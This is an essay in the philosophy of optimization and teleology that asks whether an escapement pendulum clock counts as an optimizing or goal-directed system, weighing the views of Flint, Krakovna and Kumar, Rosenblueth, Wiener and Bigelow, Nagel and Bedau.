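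For the oscillator, this means saying how likely each starting state is. The figure of 9.3 bits assumes that all equal areas of the disc are equally likely. If all starting amplitudes between 0 and 10 are equally likely instead, the chance of starting within the tolerance is 1 in 250, and the score falls to 8.0 bits. If the owner always starts the oscillator at an amplitude between 1.9 and 2.1, the chance is 1 in 5 and the score is 2.3 bits. I think stating the probabilities improves honesty more than precision, because it makes the assumption visible but somebody still has to choose them.

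*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from the hope that optimization might be measured on a universal scale, as Claude Shannon showed information can be measured in bits. The oscillator's score is useful for comparing two systems with the same space, starting states and tolerance, as in each row of the table, but it is far from an absolute measure of strength.

The score also doesn't reflect how hard the target was to reach. In a discussion beneath *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter compared a process that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest of many hills. If the landscapes are equally large, both processes get the same number of bits, although the second seems more capable. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only the size of the target, not the structure of the space around it. An oscillator resembles the process with only one hill to climb,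 because it returns to its loop after any disturbance that doesn't leave it exactly at rest.

### Dimensions that settle by themselves

A commenter on Flint's essay raised a more serious objection. One can add to any system's state space dummy dimensions, extra quantities that the system's rules reset to zero at every step. The basin then includes every possible value of these quantities, while the target set includes only zero. Adding enough of them makes any convergent system look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

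If each dummy quantity can start anywhere between −10 and 10 and counts as settled once it is within 0.02 of zero, it multiplies the ratio by 500 and adds about 9 bits to the oscillator's score. Ten of them raise the score from 9.3 bits to about 99 without changing how the oscillator moves.

The commenter's less artificial example was a program that only sets a variable to zero. With a 64-bit variable, the program scores 64 bits, almost seven times the oscillator's score, and a longer variable would score more. Similarly, a knock on a real clock's case makes the wood vibrate and stirs the air inside, and both motions die down whether or not the clock is running. Including these motions in the state space would raise the clock's score without making it any better at recovering its swing.

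One remedy is to use the simplest adequate description of the system, which for a clock would leave out the vibrating wood. The commenter considered this but doubted that two observers with different ideas of simplicity would agree on the result. The clock still counts as an optimizing system despite the objection, because its swing also converges when the wood is left out. But the objection does rule out using a large number of bits as evidence that something is more than a simple machine.

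### Repeating and returning in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar avoid some of these difficulties by working in a world where every state and rule is explicit. That world is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

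The candidate for an optimizing system is a finite pattern of live cells. Krakovna and Kumar call its surroundings the context, which is another pattern on the same grid. One pastes the first pattern into the second, with a border one cell wide, and lets the rules run. A target is a set of states of the whole board. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if the board reaches the target at some point from every context in the set. The largest such set is the pattern's basin of attraction. The larger the set of contexts and the smaller the target, the more the pattern resembles an optimizing system, though Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure either size.

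In this scheme, whatever disturbs a pattern partway through a run is part of the context from the start, rather than added from outside later. For a clock, the equivalent would be a starting state that includes a person about to bump into the case.

Two small patterns illustrate the difference between recovering and merely continuing. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally across the board, regaining its shape every four steps. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to a satellite, because it doesn't return to its original path if a collision redirects it. An eater is a stationary pattern that can absorb a glider arriving from the right direction and then regain its own shape. Its target is a board empty except for the eater, and it reaches this target from many contexts with gliders in different places. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to a ball in a valley.

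Patterns that repeat also satisfy the definition of robustness, but only trivially. A blinker is a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. It is robust for its own cycle within a set of contexts whose only member is the empty board. Deleting any one of its cells kills the other two at the next step and leaves the board empty.

Repeating is a weaker condition than returning because it constrains only the states already in the cycle, while returning also constrains the states around it. If the only context is a quiet room, a clock and a frictionless pendulum are both robust for the swing they started with. If the contexts also include one in which somebody bumps the pendulum, only the clock is robust for that swing. The clock repeats like a blinker in the Game of Life, but it also recovers from disturbances, as an eater does.

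Dummy dimensions also appear in the Game of Life. Krakovna and Kumar noticed that any finite pattern is robust to a few stray cells far away on the board, because isolated cells die. By that standard, every finite pattern would be an optimizing system, which they call uninteresting. A commenter suggested treating parts of the board that never affect each other as independent systems. The same rule would keep dust settling on a clock's case from adding to the clock's score.

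### Why a bottle cap fails

The bottle cap was Filan's example of something a definition of optimization should exclude, and Flint's definition excludes it. Flint takes the system to be a bottle, its cap and the water molecules, and the target set to be the states with all the molecules inside. The basin is the same set, because a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in. The ratio of basin to target is therefore one, and the score is zero bits.

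The cap keeps a small set of states from spreading out, whereas the clock draws a larger set of states together. A pendulum that starts a degree too wide ends up on the same loop as pendulums that start elsewhere, but a water molecule that starts a centimeter outside the bottle does not end up inside. Flint compares the capped bottle to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but would not reassemble if it broke.

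The difference between staying in a state and returning to it can be small, as the Game of Life shows. Krakovna and Kumar compare the bottle cap to the block, a square of four live cells that never changes, and classify both as not optimizing. But as a commenter noted, the block recovers after losing any one of its cells, because the empty corner then has exactly three live neighbors. It does not recover from an extra live cell placed next to it. Under a strict reading of Flint's definition, the block is a very weak optimizing system, with a basin of at least five states and a target of one.

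A different cap could also change whether the bottle meets the definition. One reader of Flint's essay imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, with the bottle standing in a sealed room. Sooner or later, every water molecule in the room would hit the cap and end up inside, so the bottle would meet the definition. A cap that crowded the molecules into a smaller space without a supply of energy would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so a real one would need power, as a clock does.

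## The view that clocks are optimizing systems and that this does no harm

Flint keeps the definition and accepts that a clock is an optimizing system, even if that sounds odd. In the comments on the essay, Flint also accepted several other systems that converge without any apparent goal. These include a galaxy in which a large central black hole swallows the stars around it, a group of planets in which the largest absorbs the rest, and a vessel that evaporates water poured anywhere into it and condenses it in the middle. The essay says a billiard table is not an optimizing system, because moving one rolling ball changes where they all stop. But when a reader suggested a broader target that includes every state in which the balls lie still, Flint agreed that the table meets the definition.

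Flint does not think a black hole resembles an agent, because it does nothing meaningful about obstacles in its way, and Flint concluded from this example that the definition is not yet a good account of agency. The essay treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and gives a tree as an example of an optimizing system that is not a goal-directed agent. A clock can be classified the same way. Calling it an optimizing system then describes how it behaves after a push, without suggesting that it wants anything.

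Dovetail takes a similar position in *Defining optimization*, under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization". People care about optimization because it seems surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is neither. Dovetail nevertheless tends to count attractors as optimizers, with agents as the more interesting class.

One reason to accept a definition that counts clocks as optimizing systems is that wrongly including something is easier to notice than wrongly excluding it. A definition that doesn't start from an agent should help people find optimization where nobody has pointed it out, as in Filan's example of a network that optimizes for something other than its reward. Anyone can look at a clock that the definition includes and set it aside, but a clause added to exclude clocks might also exclude the network without anyone noticing. This argument is weaker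 if the definition includes too many things for people to look through.

Marvin Minsky was willing to apply even the word "goal" to simple physical systems. In *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he points out that one can predict a rolling ball's motion perfectly by treating the ball as a device whose goal is to reduce its own energy, an idea he credits to the 18th-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert. Minsky thought it futile to ask whether such a device really wants anything, and kept the word because it makes some behavior easier to describe.

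### The ball and the robot

The clock is easier to accept as an optimizing system if optimization comes in degrees, as Flint argues with the example of the ball in the valley and the robot that helps it. The robot can deal with disturbances other than barriers. If someone replaces the ball with a cube, the cube may not roll at all, but a capable robot could presumably carry it.

One can imagine a series of weaker robots between the ball alone and the ball with a capable robot. One might manage barriers up to 10 centimeters high, the next 11 centimeters, and so on. Any height chosen as the point where optimization begins would be arbitrary, so Flint puts the whole series on a single scale of robustness.

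The robot also adds new ways to fail. Reversing a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Most other damage matters less, because a robot that has stopped working leaves the ball to roll as before, unless it is in the way. So the ball with the robot survives nearly everything that the ball alone survives, and a good deal more.

A gradual series makes a strict all-or-none rule harder to defend, though it doesn't show that its two ends are alike, since day also turns gradually into night. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) object to the assumption that living things have goals and non-living things have none at all. On their account, a thing is goal-directed when something larger, which they call a field, surrounds and guides it, as the sound from a ship guides a homing torpedo. CLEA, a research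 center in Brussels, wrote in its announcement of a seminar by McShea that the theory "outrageously" grants some goal-directedness to simple physical systems.

A clock seems to fit this theory less well than a ball in a valley. Gravity surrounds the ball and guides it to the bottom. Gravity surrounds the pendulum too, but the escapement, a small mechanism inside the clock, keeps the pendulum swinging.

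### Goals that take work to maintain

Heylighen, who also identifies goals with attractors, begins with an old worry that a goal lies in the future and so cannot affect the present. If a goal is an attractor, the worry disappears, because ordinary causes acting at each moment bring the system to the same region from many starting points. He explains traditional signs of goal-directedness in the same way, including equifinality, persistence (returning to a course after a disturbance), plasticity (reaching the goal from different starting points) and negative feedback (in which a deviation leads to its own correction).

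His further requirement, that the attractor be far from equilibrium, is easier to understand in terms of work. In *Goal-directedness*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn write that a goal-directed system has to work to reach and maintain its goal, which would not be an equilibrium without that work. Their standard example is a thermostat-controlled room, which gets cold in winter if the heating fails.

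This rules out the billiard table and the galaxy with its black hole as well as the ball, but a running clock still qualifies. It needs very little work, which a five-kilogram weight can supply at about a tenth of a milliwatt by sinking 1.5 meters in eight days. The pendulum never settles in one state, but this doesn't disqualify the clock, because *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) allows a goal to be a stable pattern in time. A candle flame seems to qualify as well.

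Heylighen and his colleagues also require active intervention, and it is less clear that a clock meets this requirement. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold, but an escapement pushes the pendulum at every swing, whatever the swing's width, and friction alone reduces a swing that is too wide. Busseniers and colleagues add that the system must choose its direction, or at least appear to. They contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat that zigzags against the wind. The clock resembles the boat in that the swing it settles into doesn't depend on the direction of the last disturbance, but nothing in the clock chooses a direction.

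If a clock has a goal on this account, the goal comes from its designer. Heylighen and Joslyn say this of thermostats, and contrast them with organisms, whose basic goal of survival comes from natural selection. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) still treats goals as a matter of degree but sets a stricter condition. A system far from equilibrium must also acquire reliable information about its environment, in a way that depends on its history, and use that information to keep itself viable. An ordinary pendulum clock does not acquire or use information in this way.

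### Nagel's objection

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau considers counting every system that returns to an equilibrium as goal-directed, including pendulums and marbles in bowls. He calls this a radical move and rejects it. One of his reasons comes from Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who explained goals in terms of persistence and plasticity. Nagel conceded that these two properties alone would make nearly every process goal-directed, which would make the term superfluous, so he added a condition about independent variables.

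Readers of Flint's essay found many such processes. Knives in use get duller from almost any starting state, and leaves in the sun turn yellow. The best example is a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from any starting pattern that doesn't vaporize it. In an insulated copper bar 30 centimeters long, the unevenness falls to 1/e of its initial size in about 80 seconds, several times faster than the clock with Q = 1000 recovers its swing. The insulated bar also has a free variable comparable to the clock's phase, its average temperature, which a burst of heat from outside raises permanently.

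Many things still fail Flint's definition, which partly answers Nagel. A satellite and a frictionless pendulum don't return to their old motion after a disturbance, and a bottle cap doesn't put escaped water back. So the term "optimizing system" still excludes some things, though it covers both clocks and builders.

The other part of this view is that a quantity can be useful even if everything has some of it. Every object has mass, and we still want to know how much. Someone who accepts that clocks are optimizing systems can say the same of optimization, provided there is a good way to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose two measures. Persistence is how much more likely something is to move towards its goal after a disturbance than it would be by chance. Plasticity depends on how much longer its route is than a direct one as it starts farther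 from the goal. Lee and McShea applied both measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and a person following a heat gradient. But they give no cut-off, and say that the measurements alone cannot identify a goal-directed system.

Bedau's other objection is that a faulty system would have the wrong goal. Under Flint's definition, if a worn clock settles at a narrower swing than its maker intended, the narrower swing is its target. A stopped clock also counts as an optimizing system, since its pendulum returns to rest after a light tap. Such cases are a serious problem for a theory of goals, but less so for Flint, whose target set is just where the system tends to go. The maker's intention is a separate fact that we need in order to call the clock faulty.

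### Why counting atoms does not exclude the metal bar

Flint tried to exclude some of the readers' examples by counting arrangements of atoms. One reader had asked about a hot rock cooling in air. In nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms, the rock and the air have about the same temperature. The target set is therefore almost as large as the whole state space, but the definition requires a small target set. The same argument would exclude the metal bar.

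It would also exclude the ball in the valley, as another reader replied. There are very few ways for the ball's energy to go into rolling, and vastly more for it to go into warming the ball and the ground. The same is true of a clock, because the energy of its sinking weight ends up as heat in the gears and the air. It would even exclude the builders, because they turn their food into heat. If the chamber is perfectly sealed, Liouville's theorem applies to all its atoms together, so no set of exact arrangements can shrink into a smaller one.

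Convergence therefore appears only in a coarser description, such as the width of a pendulum's swing or the position of a house's walls. At that level of detail, the bar's even temperature is also a small target. Flint could describe the clock coarsely and the bar finely, but would then need a reason for treating them differently.

### Whether degree alone ranks a clock below an agent

The reader who proposed the metal bar noticed that it seems more robust than an AI system. The bar still conducts heat after a tiny piece of it is removed, but removing a tiny piece of a computer may disable it completely. The reader still found an AI that competently pursues complex goals far more interesting, and suggested extending the definition to capture the difference. Otherwise, someone using the definition to study AI might find that a program keeps the average size of its network weights within some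 range, and have no way to tell whether this matters.

The bar also scores high when optimization is measured in bits. Suppose someone describes it by its temperature at ten points, each of which may start up to 10 degrees from room temperature and counts as settled within 0.02 degrees of room temperature. Left in the room, the bar scores about 90 bits, compared with 9.3 for the van der Pol oscillator. Unlike the dummy dimensions, these temperatures are real properties of the bar.

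Lee and McShea's measures give a similar result for a clock. The width of an idealized clock's swing always moves towards its target after a push, and takes the most direct route from any starting width in its basin. The clock would therefore get the best possible score on both measures, whereas a bacterium would score lower because it keeps drifting off course as it swims towards food. Lee and McShea avoid this comparison because they designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, but anyone who relies on degree alone has to make it.

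One remedy is to ignore damage to the mechanism and count only disturbances to the things it acts on. A computer's fragile circuits would then no longer count against it. But this requires a boundary between the mechanism and its surroundings, which a metal bar doesn't have. Agents don't have to be fragile anyway. Another reader pointed out that a well-designed AI should keep working when one of its servers fails, and Flint agreed.

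A more promising proposal, also from the comments, uses Flint's definition to measure generality. An object solves a task if adding it to some surroundings turns the whole into an optimizing system for the task's target. An object is more general if it can solve more tasks and more varied ones. Adding an escapement and a weight to a pendulum produces a steady swing, and perhaps the same parts would work with pendulums of slightly different lengths. A builder can put up a house, repair the clock and do thousands of other things. Flint liked this measure, under which the clock is far less general than the builder even though the clock recovers more reliably from a push.

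The proposal covers only "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, and not tasks such as getting air molecules into one particular arrangement. Without this restriction, one could credit the metal bar with a separate task for every temperature at which it might settle. The proposal includes no rule for which tasks are interesting, so the ranking still depends on somebody's judgment about what is worth doing.

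## The view that a repeating motion is not a goal

The clock was an example in debates about purpose long before Flint's essay. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes of their own but that clocks do not. A clock runs in an orderly way, and its maker built it for a purpose, but they saw no final condition towards which its movement is directed. On this view a goal is a final condition, so a motion that repeats forever cannot have one.

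Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one. The paper became one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

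### Where the clock falls in the 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and his co-authors classify behavior by what an observer can detect from outside the object. They first divide it by the source of its energy. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw, while a clock is active because its raised weight stores the energy that moves it.

They then divide active behavior into purposeful and purposeless. Behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They classify the clock as purposeless, along with the roulette wheel, which people design to be so, and the gun, which someone can aim at a target or fire at random.

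Rosenblueth and colleagues further divide purposeful behavior by whether signals from the goal change it while it is under way. A snake may strike at a frog too fast for such signals to arrive in time, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism keeps correcting its course. The torpedo's behavior depends on its margin of error, the difference between its present state and the final one. They reserve the word "teleological" for behavior controlled by this kind of negative feedback. Some teleological behavior is also predictive. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba only follows whatever attracts it.

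"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the clock as "purposeless (or random)", which is an odd label for a machine it calls orderly. The paper admits that each of its divisions picks out one interesting feature and leaves an "amorphous remainder". Putting the clock in that remainder shows only that it has no goal as the paper defines the word, so the argument depends on the definition.

### Whether a clock has a final condition

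A clock that keeps good time seems to meet half of the definition, because it has a correlation in time with another object. If its owner has set it to local time, it shows twelve each day when the sun is close to its highest point. But the clock already agreed with the sun when it started and doesn't get any closer, so the agreement is not a condition that it finally reaches.

The only final condition a clock reaches by itself is a standstill. In *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the idea that a machine can have an internal goal, Rózsahegyi (1969) considers a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. Its hands rest in a definite position, but nobody would call that position the clock's goal, and it doesn't help explain how the clock ran before.

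Another problem with requiring a goal to be a final condition is that thermostats and steam engine governors would then have no goals. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees all winter, and a governor keeps an engine near a set speed, but neither ever finishes. Engineers had used negative feedback in both long before 1943, as Pickering points out. If a condition that a device maintains can also be a goal, the lack of an end point no longer excludes the clock, which maintains the width of its swing.

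According to Wright's *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that a process is directed to a type of event if it would end in such an event under varied conditions, with none occurring earlier in the process. Nothing that happens in a running clock passes this test, because every swing and tick has happened before. Wright objects that a goal need not come last. Someone on a trip to the zoo may stop for lunch, and lunch is a goal even though the trip continues. Braithwaite thought his analysis also covered systems like a furnace with a thermostat. Wright takes this to mean that the process would have to keep some quantity within a range, instead of ending in a particular event. The width of a clock's swing is such a quantity.

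Perry's (1917) account of tendency helps to explain why a running clock doesn't look purposeful. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he wrote that people speak of a tendency when the later part of a process differs from the earlier part in some remarkable way. The process may take on a new character, as when a moving body comes to rest, or it may meet some process outside it. A clock started with too wide a swing does change in this way, but only for half an hour or so. Most people see a clock only after its swing has settled, when each swing looks like the last.

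### Taylor's criticism and the reply

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that if behavior is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also complained that the paper leaves "correlation" undefined, and took it to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship. He gave the hands of a clock as one example of a stricter sense, in which the relationship must be constant, but thought that this sense would make no difference to the paper's argument.

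In the looser sense of "correlated," a clock is correlated with everything around it, including the wall it hangs on, so the word excludes nothing. In the stricter sense, a good clock is correlated with the sun but a badly adjusted one is not. In both senses, only the word "final" can exclude the good clock from the definition.

One of his counterexamples was a torpedo that a ship hauls in by a rope tied to its nose. The torpedo reaches the ship, and the rope pulls it back into line if it strays. The 1943 classification can exclude this torpedo at the first step because the ship supplies the energy, which makes the torpedo passive. A torpedo that has its own motor and uses the rope only for steering would be harder to exclude.

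Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, remarking that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism was steering. According to Rózsahegyi, they also allowed for negative goals, since a light-sensitive machine can avoid light as well as seek it. They held that human purposes are irrelevant to whether a machine is purposeful.

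If they are right about human purposes, we cannot say that a clock has the goal of showing the right time just because people build clocks to do that. We would have to find the goal in how the clock behaves.

The rejoinder conceded that the reply it answered had removed some difficulties, and that it would have been better to offer a positive account of purpose from the start. It then gave one in terms of belief and desire, both understood broadly. On this account, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. The rejoinder also returned to an earlier worry that one cannot identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If having a goal requires beliefs and desires, a clock has no goal, whether or not its motion repeats.

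Rózsahegyi agrees that we can't explain a machine's goal without mentioning the people who made it. But she adds that serving human purposes is not enough to give a machine a goal, because a hunting rifle serves them too. The appearance of a target changes how the whole mechanism of a homing torpedo operates, whereas a rifle fires the same way whether or not anything is in front of it. By this test an ordinary clock is like the rifle, since it runs the same way whether its hands are right or wrong.

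### The swing recovers but the time does not

A better version of the view doesn't require an end point. It is based on comparing the width of swing that a clock returns to after a disturbance with the clock's purpose, which is to show the right time.

Suppose a clock's pendulum normally swings 2 degrees to either side, with a period of 2 seconds and a Q of 1000. A knock at the bottom of the swing widens it by 10%, to 2.2 degrees. A pendulum that swings θ radians to either side has a period longer than that of a very small swing by the fraction θ²/16. This fraction is 76 parts per million at 2 degrees and 92 at 2.2 degrees. The owner has set the clock to keep correct time at 2 degrees, so after the knock it runs slow by 16 parts per million.

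In the energy model of the escapement, the excess energy takes 318 seconds to fall to 1/e of its initial size. The excess in θ² is proportional to the excess energy, so it falls at the same rate. The total time lost is therefore the initial rate of loss multiplied by 318 seconds:

0.000016 × 318 s ≈ 0.005 s.

Once the swing has recovered, the clock is about 5 milliseconds slow. If nothing else disturbs it, it will still be that slow next month. In Denny's model, where the swing takes twice as long to recover, the clock ends up about 10 milliseconds slow.

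No one would notice a five-millisecond error, but such errors can add up. A hundred of these knocks leave the clock half a second slow if the swing recovers from each one before the next. Knocks that narrow the swing by 10% make the clock gain 4.6 milliseconds each, so the errors from a mixture of both kinds partly cancel.

If the same knock comes at the end of the swing instead of the bottom, it directly shifts the phase by about 32 milliseconds in either direction. Larger errors are easy to produce without touching the pendulum. If someone turns the hands back three hours, the swing is unaffected and the clock stays three hours slow.

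We can put this in Flint's terms by choosing a different target set, the states in which the hands are within a second of the right time. A clock that starts in this set stays there for a while, but a clock that starts outside it has no tendency to enter. The clock therefore fails the definition for this target, just as the bottle cap does, although it is an optimizing system if the target is a width of swing.

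One can object that the steady swing is a means to the right time. If the swing stayed 10% too wide, the clock would lose 1.4 seconds every day. Because the swing recovers, the loss stops at 5 milliseconds, which explains why clockmakers care about the width of the swing. But the recovery only stops the error from growing and does not correct an error that the clock already has, whatever the cause.

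### Clocks that a signal corrects

Some clocks do reduce their error in time. Imagine one that receives a time signal every hour and removes 20% of whatever error it has. If e is the error, then

e(next) = 0.8e.

A clock that starts 1 second slow is 0.8 seconds slow after the first correction and 0.64 after the second. The error first falls below a tenth of a second after the eleventh correction, when it is 0.086 seconds. An ordinary clock would still be 1 second slow.

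This rule has the same form as the one for the pendulum's energy, so the two clocks converge in the same mathematical way, but the quantity that converges is different.

A real clock also drifts between signals. If this one loses a tenth of a second every hour, its error settles at 0.5 seconds just before each correction and 0.4 seconds just after, because at that point the correction exactly makes up for the drift. The clock therefore tends towards a small fixed error rather than the zero error its owner wants.

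William Hamilton Shortt developed a well-known clock of this general kind in the early 1920s. It has two pendulums: a master, which swings in a partial vacuum with almost nothing disturbing it, and a slave, in a separate case, which times the pushes that keep the master going. Such a system could keep time to within a few seconds a year, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Shortt Free Pendulum System No 16*. On 1 January 1925, the Royal Observatory adopted an earlier Shortt clock as its standard for sidereal time, which follows the stars.

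The slave clock runs slightly slow on purpose, usually by about six seconds a day according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Shortt Free Pendulum System, No. 3*. Every 30 seconds, just after the master gets its push, an electrical pulse pulls a small metal blade into the path of a spring on the slave's pendulum. If the slave is late, the spring hits the blade, which pushes the pendulum back towards the middle sooner. If the slave is early, the spring has already passed and misses the blade.

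In normal running, the spring hits the blade at every other pulse. Without these hits, the slave would lose six seconds a day, or 2.1 milliseconds between pulses, so each hit has to advance it by about 4.2 milliseconds. If a jolt leaves the slave 20 milliseconds late, the spring hits at every pulse, and the slave gains a net 2.1 milliseconds each time until it catches up in about five minutes. If the jolt leaves it 20 milliseconds early, the spring misses every time and the slave's slow rate brings it back, also in about five minutes.

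The signal need not come from a master pendulum in the same system. The Clockworks describes an early clock, of the make Shortt used for his slave clocks, to which someone later added the same device. That clock also runs slightly slow, and an outside impulse corrects it.

The slave pendulum meets most of the 1943 definition of teleological behavior. It keeps a definite correlation in time with another object, the master, because signals from the master change its motion according to its error. Yet it repeats its motion just as an ordinary clock does, and it has no final condition either. So repetition can't be what makes the ordinary clock purposeless, unless the slave is purposeless too. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could have used a better reason from their own paper, which is that an ordinary clock's error in time has no effect on how it runs.

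Friction and the escapement together reduce deviations from the normal width of the swing, so a defender of the ordinary clock might call them negative feedback. But the paper requires signals from the goal, and it is hard to say what would send them. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that a final state lies in the future and so can't send signals now. The sender must be an object that already exists, such as the ship that a torpedo is following. The normal width of a swing is not such an object, though the master pendulum is.

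But Scheffler did not think that having a goal requires such an object. One of his examples, Wright reports, was a man groping in the dark for matches that aren't there. The man clearly has a goal, though there are no matches to guide his hand. By contrast, if someone cuts the wire from the master, the slave pendulum keeps swinging and falls six seconds further behind every day, and nothing in its behavior suggests that it still has the goal of keeping up. So if the slave has a goal, it has one only as long as the signals arrive.

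### Cycles that people aim at

Many activities with a purpose repeat. A night guard walks the same round every hour, animals breathe in and out, and a farmer rotates wheat, beans and barley. None of these activities has a final condition, but it would be strange to conclude that the guard and the farmer have no goals.

Some of these cycles also have a free phase, as a clock does, meaning that nothing restores their original timing after a disturbance shifts it. If a flood ruins the bean crop, the farmer may plant beans again the following year, and the rotation then stays a year behind. Someone who holds their breath for half a minute breathes harder afterwards, which brings the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood back to normal, but the breathing doesn't return to its old schedule. A lasting shift in phase counts against a goal only if the goal specifies a time, as the goal of showing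 the right time does.

The usual reply is that the cycle in these cases is a means to something else. The guard wants the building to be safe, breathing supplies the blood with oxygen, and the farmer wants fertile soil. When the cycle stops serving that purpose, it changes. A guard who smells smoke leaves the route, a runner breathes faster, and a farmer whose beans keep getting diseased grows something else. A pendulum clock, by contrast, keeps swinging the same way even when it is three hours wrong.

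This reply covers many cases but not all of them, because people sometimes want the cycle itself. A child on a playground swing may want to keep swinging to a certain height for as long as possible. The child pumps harder when the swing gets too low and eases off when it gets too high, but doesn't care where in the cycle the swing is at any particular time. The target is a loop with a free phase, as it is for a clock's pendulum. If the child has a goal and the clock does not, the reason can't be that the clock's motion repeats, since the child's does too.

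Even with this example, comparing what a device returns to with what it is for still counts against the pendulum clock, but it doesn't count against every self-sustained oscillator. A metronome is for keeping a steady tempo and doesn't need to match the time of day. One of the small metronomes in Pantaleone's experiments ticks 208 times a minute, and a push that widens its swing by 10% slows it to about 206. If his model is right, most of that difference is gone within ten seconds. The escapement and spring then have the metronome back at exactly the tempo its owner wants, although neither it nor the clock contains any representation of a goal.

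## The view that goals need more than recovery from disturbance

A metronome returns to the tempo its owner wants after a disturbance, so anyone who thinks it has no goal has to say what it lacks. Some philosophers have looked for the missing condition in how a system's parts work together. Others think the recovery has to be good for something, or that a system with goals has to keep itself in existence.

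### Plasticity and persistence

Ernest Nagel's account of goals rests on two properties. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach it from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the outcome. Bedau illustrates both with Nagel's example of the water in a mammal's blood, which is normally about 90% water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water and its muscles adjust how fast they release it, until the share is back near 90%.

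Nagel also had a more formal version, which the philosopher Matthew Tugby sets out in *Teleology*. Suppose a system is in its goal state, and a change in one part would take it out of that state if everything else stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if other things then change in a way that keeps it in the goal state or brings it back. The wider the range of changes it can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

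A clock fits this definition, but the correction comes from friction with the air and between the clock's moving parts. In the energy model, the escapement supplies as much energy after a push as before it, and only the loss to friction changes. An animal's kidneys, by contrast, compensate by working at a different rate.

### The equilibrium problem

Plasticity and persistence are too common to show that a system has a goal. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side, and rolls back if something knocks it away. A pendulum hanging in a draft behaves similarly. Bedau takes it as obvious that neither has a goal. The "equilibrium problem", as he calls it, is to find a condition that excludes both but still counts the kidneys as having a goal.

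The clock is a less obvious case than the marble. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) describes a dispute between Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought a goal-directed process is one controlled by a program. Mayr wanted to exclude processes that merely happen automatically. Nagel objected that this exclusion, if applied consistently, would also rule out the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

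Bedau notes that some equilibrium states consist of regular motion, and gives a frictionless pendulum as his example. Like Flint's satellite, the pendulum does not return to its old motion after a push, so it is neither plastic nor persistent with respect to that motion. If its equilibrium were defined more loosely, as swinging at any width, hardly any push would take it out of that state, so it would rarely have anything to recover from. An escapement clock would have been a better example, because its pendulum does return to its cycle after a push. Bedau does not discuss such clocks, so the verdicts on them below are not his.

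### Six attempts to exclude the pendulum

Bedau considers six conditions that would make precise the idea that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals, and argues that each one fails.

Nagel required that independent variables govern the system, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. If two such variables are enough, this requirement excludes the marble and the simple pendulum. But a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature meets the requirement, because temperature and gravity are independent, and it still has no goal. A pendulum hanging from a balloon has no goal either. Changes in air pressure move the balloon and pendulum up and down, which slightly alters the pull of gravity.

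An escapement clock also passes, because at any given moment its pendulum could be swinging at any width, whatever the size of the driving weight. It even resembles the rubber pendulum, since a steel pendulum rod grows by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius of warming, which makes the clock lose about half a second a day. This change in length does not make the clock more purposeful.

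One could require a goal-directed system to have at least two independent restoring forces. This would exclude both altered pendulums, in which only gravity brings the bob back, but not the system that regulates the blood's water content, which the kidneys and the muscles restore separately. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. It meets the requirement, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the lowest point, but adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal.

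The clock passes again. Gravity brings its bob back to the middle but does not correct the width of its swing. Friction removes any excess width, and the impulse from the escapement makes up any deficit. One can change either without the other, for example by hanging a different weight. Gravity or the magnet alone would bring the steel bob to the bottom, but it takes both friction and the impulse to bring the clock's swing to 3 degrees. Friction alone would stop the pendulum, and the impulse alone would widen its swing until the bob hit the case.

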